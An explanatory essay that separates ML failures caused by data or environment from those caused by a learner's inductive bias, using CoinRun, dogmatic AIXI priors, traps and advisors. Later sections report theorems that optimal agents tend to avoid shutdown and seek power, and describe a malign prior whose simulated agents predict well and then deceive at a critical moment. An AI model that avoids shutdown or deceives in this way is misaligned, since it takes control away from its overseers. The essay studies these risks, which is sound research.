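# Separating dangers in the world from dangers in the learner's inductive bias

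## Inductive bias, training data and the world a system is used in

A machine-learning system can go wrong because of its surroundings or because of the way it learns. Problems in the surroundings include misleading training data, a faulty reward signal and mistakes that nobody can undo. The way a system learns matters because many different rules usually fit the same training data, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it ends up with. Knowing the source of a failure helps engineers decide whether to change the data or the learner.

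In a well-known small example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that generates its own levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to run right.

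This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was correct throughout. The result does not show that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective.

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found the same behaviour with the coin in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident quite often, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the small gap.

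Either the level design or the learner could be blamed for the failure. The designers always put the coin in the same place, so "go right" and "get the coin" both earned full reward on those levels, and the learner learned "go right". A cause is world-side if changing the data, reward or surroundings while keeping the learner removes the failure, and learner-side if changing only the learner removes it. One failure can have causes of both kinds, although whether the two can be clearly separated is disputed.

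The failure in CoinRun certainly has a world-side cause, since Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin more often when some training levels had the coin away from its usual place. The evidence for a learner-side cause is less clear. *CoinRun* describes an agent with a different learning algorithm, ACE, that did turn back for the coin. But ACE also kept learning in the test levels, without any reward, so it differed from the standard agent in the levels it had learned from as well as in its algorithm.

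### What inductive bias is and where it sits

The learner is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. A hypothesis is any rule it could learn, such as "go right" or "get the coin". The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from, and the deployment distribution is the range the system meets in use. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call these the empirical and the population distribution, and point out that developers have no access to the population distribution, so they have to train on a finite dataset or a simulation.

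In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network went by position. It still classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions were mixed up. Since all three rules fit the training pictures, the pictures alone can't explain why the network learned the one it did.

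In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than whether it fits the examples. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives an everyday example. Someone logs their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines past the edges of the chart. This works well between the points, but beyond them the line rises or falls forever, whatever the data, while real energy goes up and down.

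A neural network's inductive bias comes from several sources, the most obvious being its architecture, the way its parts connect. The star-and-moon network was fully connected. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so it could not have used position in that way. Changing the architecture while keeping the same pictures removes the failure, so the failure has a cause in the learner.

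The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is another source of inductive bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They compared three optimisers from the same starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact, used fewer dimensions for their internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with the more common SGD and AdamW. These toy experiments illustrate that an optimiser can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns.

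Initial weights can matter more than architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 430 models of four architectures. They used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights (and, here, step sizes) suited to learning new tasks. In one task, the networks had to learn a concept from five example images. The architectures' average accuracies ranged from 63.5% to 71.7% with random starting weights and from 82.3% to 85.8% after meta-learning, so the gap between best and worst shrank by more than half. All four architectures still did badly on problems very different from those used in meta-learning.

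Pretraining, a first round of training on broad data, also acts through the initial weights, because fine-tuning on a narrower task starts from the weights it produces. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes this effect in diagonal linear networks, a much simplified kind, and derives the error after fine-tuning from the starting weights, the tasks and the amount of data. In these networks, the relative size of the weights in different layers is important.

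Pretraining makes it harder to separate the learner from its data. A tendency that a model picked up in pretraining came from data, but for the purposes of fine-tuning it is part of the learner. Geirhos and colleagues go further and list training data among the things that determine inductive bias. Bencomo and colleagues use the term for the factors other than the data, and only this narrower usage lets us ask whether a failure came from the data or from the inductive bias.

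### Prior odds and evidence

A prior is inductive bias written as probabilities: the weight each hypothesis has before the learner sees any data. Bayes' rule gives the weights afterwards. For two hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

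Suppose a learner starts with odds of 8:1 for "go right" over "get the coin". An ordinary level, with the coin at the right end, fits both hypotheses equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 8:1. A thousand such levels would still leave them at 8:1. If the learner then sees one level with the coin somewhere else, and the outcome is ten times more likely under "get the coin", the ratio is 1/10 and the odds drop to 0.8:1. "Get the coin" is now slightly ahead, at about 56%. A second such level would raise it to about 93%.

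Changing the learner would also have worked. A learner that started at 1:8 would have favoured the coin, and no number of ordinary levels would have changed that.

The numbers are invented. A neural network does not carry out this calculation, so researchers have to infer its bias from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. No training maze had separated colour from shape, so the preference for colour had to come from the learner. They suggest more diverse environments or a different inductive bias as possible remedies, which correspond to the two factors on the right of the formula.

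Underspecification occurs when many different solutions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found it in applications from medical imaging to language processing. Models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, scored alike on held-out data from the training distribution but differently on stress tests designed to probe particular behaviours. Standard testing therefore cannot show which solution a developer has.

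D'Amour and colleagues also use variation between identically trained models as a diagnostic. If a defect came from a mismatch between training and use, these models should share it. If they differ, the training data left the choice between hypotheses open. But agreement between models does not show that the data settled the choice, because a strong inductive bias can lead to the same hypothesis every time. For example, CoinRun agents trained with several different random seeds consistently ran to the right, even though their training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from moving right.

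"Go right" was one of several substitute goals that fit the training levels, and "go to the wall" was another. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The researchers attribute this disagreement to different inductive biases in the critic and the part that chooses actions. The two parts also have different jobs in training, which could explain some of the disagreement.

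The coin's position is an example of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in training and fails in use. In statistics, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the term instead means a correlation without a causal link, such as the one between tides and night-time light, which both depend on the moon. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies it to any correlation between the target and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Others come from how people collect data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

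A shortcut is an easily learned feature that a trained model relies on in place of the intended one. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and some learners trained on that data may rely on it as a shortcut while others don't.

Sometimes, however, the training data favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the image, so the ink could predict cancer better than the visible skin could. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio then favours the wrong hypothesis. If each picture favours "look for ink" by only 1.1 to 1, a hundred pictures multiply the odds by nearly 14,000, enough to outweigh prior odds of a thousand to one against it. A learner that could not use ink would avoid this shortcut but score worse on the training distribution.

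### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that has no bias, simply follows the data, and still does better than guessing across all possible problems. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target rules on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as there are on which the second does.

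Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. Its average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8, or one half. Averaged over all eight histories, predicting more of the same does no better than always predicting a reversal.

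Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept one lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, that any procedure working from data alone must have an inductive bias. They reject the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that all algorithms are equally good. They object that giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world. He argues that performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. Whether a bias is good or bad therefore depends on the world in which the algorithm is used.

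Real-world data seems to suit neural networks fairly well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning a short program can reproduce them, while almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are not. Neural networks have a matching bias towards simplicity, and even language models with random, untrained weights favour simple sequences. Image networks also generalised on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that the researchers reshaped into pictures.

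A broadly suitable bias can still be a poor match for particular data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. Of two standard curves, GeLU did better on ordinary language and code, and ReLU did better on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, although the tuning passed only 128 numbers to the new model. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so the effect may differ at commercial scale.

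Langosco and colleagues think that "go right" was probably easier to learn than "get the coin" in CoinRun. If so, a bias towards easy rules, which is useful on most data, did harm on levels where the easy rule and the intended one led to the same behaviour.

To fix a failure by changing the data, someone has to foresee which correlation will break and then find or make examples that break it. This is easy with a coin in a video game and harder with a doctor's ink marks. Changing the learner requires no such examples, but the new bias also affects every other task the learner is used for, and by Wolpert's result its gains on some problems come with losses on others. Those losses may or may not fall on problems that arise in practice. Collecting more data without knowing the source of the failure can be wasted effort. For example, a million extra CoinRun levels of the original design would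 leave the odds at 8:1.

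## Can the two sources be separated in principle?

In the CoinRun calculation, a single level with the coin in an unusual place moved the odds from 8:1 to 0.8:1. A learner with prior odds of 0.8:1 would have started there without seeing that level. If changing the data and changing the prior can have the same effect, "misleading data" and "biased learner" may describe the same problem.

### The case against separating them

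The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued along these lines in the comments on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a blog post about how to rule out mesa-optimizers. The argument runs as follows:

1. An objective has no definite meaning without a distribution. "Maximise expected reward" needs a set of situations to average over, and the quantities in the reward have to refer to something in the learner's data or model.
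2. A change in the objective can have the same effect as a change in the data or, for a learner that uses Bayes' rule, in the prior.
3. If so, there is no line between a bad objective and bad data, or between either of them and a bad prior.

Wentworth concludes that the three "all have to be treated as a unit". One example is an image classifier trained on pictures labelled true or false. If a programmer swaps the two labels inside the objective, just before it calculates the error, the classifier learns to give the wrong answers. Swapping the labels in the dataset has exactly the same result. Everyone would call the first swap a badly specified objective, and Wentworth sees no reason to treat the second differently.

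Another example involves Dr Nefarious, an imaginary villain who manipulates people through the predictions they make. Suppose someone asks a model what Dr Nefarious will do. The answer is useless if it carries no information about the villain's plans, but if it does carry some, Dr Nefarious can choose those plans so that the answer misleads the questioner. Wentworth points out that a perfect search for the best model would not help, because nobody has worked out what the model should do in this situation. The problem is therefore not just a fault in the learner, even though it looks like a hostile agent inside the model.

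For language models, there is an exact version of the trade between prior and reward. When developers fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible result under this penalty:

fine-tuned probability of x = pretrained probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

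Here r(x) is the reward for output x, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Doubling an output's pretrained probability relative to the others has the same effect as raising its reward by β × ln 2, or about 0.07 if β is 0.1.

Researchers can also turn a prior into data. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes a method that draws practice tasks from a prior and builds the prior into a network by meta-learning on them. Such a bias can replace a lot of data. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after meta-learning, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

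It is hard to infer the source of a failure from a finished model, since different combinations of objective, data and prior could have produced the same model. The sources are still distinct, just as earning £50 more and spending £50 less are different actions with the same effect on a bank balance. Engineers usually know which dataset and which learner they used, and can replace one while keeping the other. Data also can't always compensate for the prior, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

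### Demski's reply

Demski was not persuaded either, and first pointed out that a failure can belong to two categories at once, as the Dr Nefarious case may. Demski's deeper objection was that Wentworth assumes a well-defined optimisation problem, in which every candidate model has a known score. Developers rarely have one. They want accuracy on deployment data they haven't seen, so they use training data as a stand-in, add penalties for complexity, and sometimes stop training before the training score is at its best. Stopping early would make little sense if they cared only about the training score.

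The learning algorithm therefore has to fill in information that the score leaves out. How it does so depends on its prior and on how it searches for a solution, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Demski groups them together as "inductive bias" and keeps the objective separate. Choosing a prior would give the problem a definite best answer, as Wentworth's argument requires. But then someone has to choose the right prior, which is the problem Demski was worried about.

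By this point the disagreement was largely about classification. Demski thought everyone agreed that bad priors needed solving, whatever they called the problem. Wentworth found it "very plausible" that handling uncertainty could be separated from specifying goals, but doubted that Demski had found the right way to separate them. A third commenter agreed with Wentworth that the objective, data and prior belong together, but thought that specifying them precisely enough to leave only one good solution would be about as hard as specifying the finished model.

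Demski's grouping is more useful for finding a fix, because a developer can change the architecture or optimiser without changing the reward. It is less useful when the inductive bias itself came from data.

### The answer depends on the training stage

Pretraining already makes it harder to distinguish the learner from the data, and large language models then go through several more rounds of training, each of which shapes the starting weights for the next.

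In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way on example conversations. After this step, the models scored within about one percentage point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability.

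The researchers then trained all the copies on the same pairs of better and worse replies, which made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy but by only 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The other four copies had little or no protection against this drop. The safety text helped only if it came just before fine-tuning, and it had almost no effect when it made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training.

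Whether the difference between 32.2 and 24.0 comes from data or inductive bias depends on how much of the training we consider. In the last round, the two copies had the same data and algorithm and differed only in their starting weights, so the cause is learner-side. Over the whole of training, they had the same architecture and procedure and differed only in the text they were trained on, so the cause is world-side.

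In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the tendencies towards good or bad behaviour that a model brings from pretraining. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining data, where they made up about 1% of the total. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, this model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model without the documents. But a model pretrained with documents about badly behaved AI systems also chose the misaligned option less often than the 34% baseline after the same further training. It is therefore hard to predict what bias a given set of data will leave.

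One way to make the question precise is to ask what would have happened without a particular training stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage's updates. They estimate this without retraining. The bound on their estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage began, so the effects of early stages such as pretraining are generally the hardest to estimate. In a test on photographs of faces, the estimates' correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.55 for the first of three stages and 0.84 for the last. On chest X-rays, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation.

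This method can identify which training stage a danger came from, but not whether it came from the data or the learner, because skipping a stage removes both its data and its optimiser settings. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each update) tenfold partway through training on handwritten digits, the later stage's estimated effect shrank too.

Anyone asking where a failure came from must therefore first choose a stage of training. The choice usually depends on what the person can change. A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it must treat the starting weights as part of the learner. The laboratory that trained the model could have chosen different pretraining data, so it can treat the same failure as coming from the world.

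### Asking which change removes the failure

Once the stage is settled, researchers can apply the definitions of world-side and learner-side causes by experiment. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) similarly suggests sorting failures by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were the main cause. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The rewards are the main cause if correcting a few examples would be enough, and the inductive bias is the main cause if even large changes would hardly help.

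The odds formula roughly illustrates this measure. One level with a displaced coin was enough to overturn prior odds of 8:1 for "go right". Overturning prior odds of 8 million to one would take seven such levels.

Measuring only one kind of change can mislead, however, when the data and the learner interact. The following failure rates are invented:

| | Biased learner | Neutral learner |
|---|---|---|
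| Misleading data | 80% | 10% |
| Balanced data | 10% | 5% |

Changing both the data and the learner lowers the failure rate from 80% to 5%, but how much of that 75-point drop is attributed to each depends on which one engineers change first. Whichever change they make first removes 70 points, and the second removes the other 5.

Misleading data alone add 5 points to the lowest failure rate, and so does a biased learner alone. When both are present, the rate rises by another 65 points beyond those 10, and no further experiment could attribute these 65 points to either fault alone.

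The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each source's contribution over both orders, so each gets (70 + 5) / 2, or 37.5 points. This divides the blame fairly but is a poor guide to fixing the problem, because it implies that one change would remove half of the 75 points, when either change alone would remove 70. An engineer with these results should probably make whichever change is easier and has fewer side effects, then decide whether the last 5 points are worth removing.

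The shares are sometimes unambiguous. If the failure rate were 45% with misleading data and a neutral learner, and 40% with balanced data and a biased learner, changing the learner would remove 35 points and changing the data would remove 40, whichever was changed first.

Researchers need all four cells of the table to find out which situation they are in, but many experiments fill only two. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels, for example, changed the data but not the learner. The answer also depends on what counts as "neutral" and "balanced". A learner with a strong bias towards coins would do better on the misleading levels than a neutral one, so using it as the comparison would make the original learner's bias seem more responsible for the failure.

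### Comparing with the best possible learner

Another definition compares the actual learner with a statistically optimal one, which avoids having to choose a neutral learner. Failures that the optimal learner would also have, given the same data, count as world-side, and any additional failures by the actual learner count as learner-side. If the neutral learner in the table were also optimal, 10 of the 80 points would be world-side and 70 learner-side. The split is unique because this method always changes the learner first.

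But "optimal" has to mean optimal for some distribution. If it is the training distribution, the best possible skin-cancer classifier uses the surgical ink, and the failure comes entirely from the world. If it is the deployment distribution, someone has to know that distribution, or at least how likely each possibility is.

In CoinRun, the learner's share of the failures depends on how people might use the agent. Suppose 90% of the possible uses of an agent trained on the original levels require getting the coin, and 10% require reaching the end of the level. The best choice is to go for the coin, which fails 10% of the time. An agent that runs right fails 90% of the time, so the learner accounts for 80 of those 90 percentage points. If the two uses are equally likely, every choice fails half the time, so the learner's share is zero, even though the agent and its training levels are the same.

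A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) noted that the no-free-lunch theorems lead to the same difficulty, because doing well outside the training distribution requires some constraint on what an agent may encounter there. For real tasks, the benchmark therefore needs the information whose absence, in Demski's account, makes inductive bias necessary. The benchmark works best on artificial data, where researchers know the distribution because they wrote it.

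### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers often distinguish instead between outer alignment (whether the training objective captures what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which separates what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. Hubinger's later definitions restrict "inner alignment" to mesa-optimizers and use "objective robustness" for the wider problem.

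*Goal Misgeneralization* compares the objective designers have in mind, the one they use in training, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. If the training objective differs from the intended one, the problem is reward misspecification, or outer misalignment. If the behaviour differs from the training objective, the problem is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once.

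Inner misalignment is distinct from learner-side causes. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent on a grid earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

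The reward was correct, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. Yet agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, so the failure has a cause in the world. It may also have a cause in the learner, because even the short episodes gave points for apples and never for shields, and a different learner might have made better use of that information.

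Researchers also disagree about which category training data belong to. In an earlier post, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth counted the training environment as part of the outer objective. For example, evolution selected humans for reproducing in an environment without birth control pills. Wentworth called the modern use of those pills an outer failure. After objections, Wentworth accepted that errors in generalising to new situations could form a separate category. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

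Even with agreed definitions, some cases are hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. The failure would be goal misgeneralization under the first explanation and reward misspecification under the second. Under either explanation, the obvious experiment is to add harmful questions with ratings that clearly favour refusal, keep the learner the same, and see whether the advice stops.

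## Idealised agents with bad priors or irreversible mistakes

Theorists can vary an agent's prior while holding its environment fixed, or the reverse, which is rarely possible with a real system. They also assume that the agent has unlimited computing power. It therefore can't fail by running out of time to find a good hypothesis, so any failure must come from its prior, its environment or its rule for choosing actions.

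### A prior that keeps out the evidence

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could generate the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. The starting weights, called a universal prior, depend on the programming language, but the choice of language matters little for prediction. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, and changing the language alters that length by at most a constant.

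AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses a universal prior to act. It considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for AIXI the choice of language can be disastrous. They construct a "dogmatic prior" as follows:

1. Pick any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a program can follow, however bad it is.
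2. Take an ordinary mixture of all computable environments and make a copy with one change: once the agent departs from the policy, its reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Give the copy much more prior weight than the original.

Suppose the odds are 10:1 for the copy, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the policy earns 0.3 per step. Departing from the policy leads to hell with probability 10/11. Even if the remaining 1/11 brought the maximum reward, departing would be worth only about 0.09 per step, so the agent follows the policy. While it does, the copy and the original give the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds stay at 10:1. Any reward above 0 after a departure would rule out the copy, but the agent never observes one because it never departs.

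A bad prior can make an agent perform poorly even when the world is completely harmless. In one example, an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 that random guessing would earn. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy does no better than the policy itself.

In CoinRun, a thousand ordinary levels also left the odds unchanged, but the designers had chosen those levels. Here the agent's prior determines which data it collects. Replacing the prior while keeping the world the same removes the failure, so the cause is in the learner.

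The change of language can be very small. At odds of 10:1, a program written for the ordinary language needs only about four extra bits in the dogmatic one. A predictor would make at most a few extra mistakes as a result, but an agent may follow a useless policy for its whole life. Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, although nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

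The result holds for Bayesian agents in general, provided someone can reweight the prior freely, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to a further class of environments. In the bit-prediction task, however, an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds, because later punishment does not deter it. Agents also avoid this failure if they plan further and further ahead and consider only environments in which every state is reachable from every other, because they then give no weight to permanent disaster.

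### Exploration leads into traps

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than its prior recommends, but they warn that this could lead it into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove how serious the problem is. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in every computable environment approaches the best available from wherever they are. This standard is weak in that even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, because nothing better is available there.

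Even so, such an agent is eventually either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this loss of ability as incapacitation. To see why, suppose the agent has tried something ten times without benefit and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at ten attempts, or at any other number. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

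The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything even without this assumption.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given what happens to more curious agents. Yet the same caution kept the dogmatic agent on its useless policy. Whether caution helps or harms an agent depends on whether its world is dangerous, and the agent may be unable to find that out safely.

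*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one world, action *a* earns 1 per step, but taking action *b* even once reduces the reward to 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before its first move, and a wrong first move is irreversible. For each world, a learner with a suitable prior would succeed, but no learner can be sure of succeeding in both. If the worlds are equally likely, the best possible learner fails half the time, so measured against that learner, these failures are due to the world rather than to inductive bias.

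Kosoy measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much more reward the best policy for its environment would have earned. A useful regret bound guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero. In a trap, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, which makes such a guarantee impossible. Most known bounds therefore assume either that there are no traps or that each episode starts afresh. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have such bounds in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot whose work no simulator reproduces accurately enough.

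### Asking for help

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate some decisions to an advisor, who could be a human. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If so, the advisor acts instead.

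This works if the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. When the planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold. The proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which can handle any computable environment. It consults a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. It also needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster.

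Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge of its environment. People often have this knowledge but find it hard to write down, and an advisor can pass it on through actions. This solution adds an advisor to the agent's surroundings and also changes the agent's rule for choosing actions.

### Environments that reward keeping options open

Traps are one way the layout of an environment can matter regardless of the learner. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study another in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best future reward per step available from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can either stay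 put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Their theorems do not depend on this choice of random rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one of which offers a copy of every option on the other, plus more. For any reward function that makes the smaller path better, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes the larger path at least as good. The larger path is therefore optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that this requires the agent to have no other way of reaching the two regions.

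The proportion can be much higher. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises it from a half to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a toy environment. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements of rewards across those states, and the agent does better by avoiding it in the rest.

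These results are about environments, since the proofs involve no prior, training data or learning algorithm. They apply only to optimal policies, although a later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

A more serious limit is that "most reward functions" refers to a count, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. If they reward only the shutdown state, shutting down is optimal. Treating every rearrangement equally is a mathematical convenience, like the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems. Predicting what a trained system will do still requires knowing its reward and how its inductive bias affects the goal it learns. Power here also means having options, which need not involve control over people.

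### Hypotheses that contain agents

A system that only makes predictions has no need to explore. But in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior could be dangerous even then, because it might be a malign prior, one that gives much weight to hypotheses that predict well until a harmful prediction pays. The argument runs as follows:

1. A universal prior includes short programs that simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can produce very rich patterns.
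2. Some of these universes produce intelligent life. The program doesn't need to describe it, because it evolves from simple rules.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out that people elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make decisions. If so, anything these people read out from the inhabitants' universe could affect their predictions.
4. The inhabitants simulate worlds where such decisions are important, pick one at random, and reproduce the data that a predictor there would see.
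5. In some cases they happen to match the real data. Their program then predicts as well as an honest one, which has to specify the laws of physics and the location of, say, one particular camera.
6. At a critical moment, the inhabitants send a false prediction that serves their own interests.

If the honest program took 1,000 bits and the malign one 990, the malign one would start with 1,024 times the prior weight of the honest one, and that ratio would hold for as long as both predicted equally well. These lengths are invented, and the disagreement is largely about what the real ones would be.

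The limit on wrong predictions offers little protection. Demski notes in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they happen. A malign program loses weight once its prediction is seen to be false, so the damage would be limited where no single mistake matters much. The danger is greatest when an agent with a bad prior faces a trap, where a single mistake can be irreversible.

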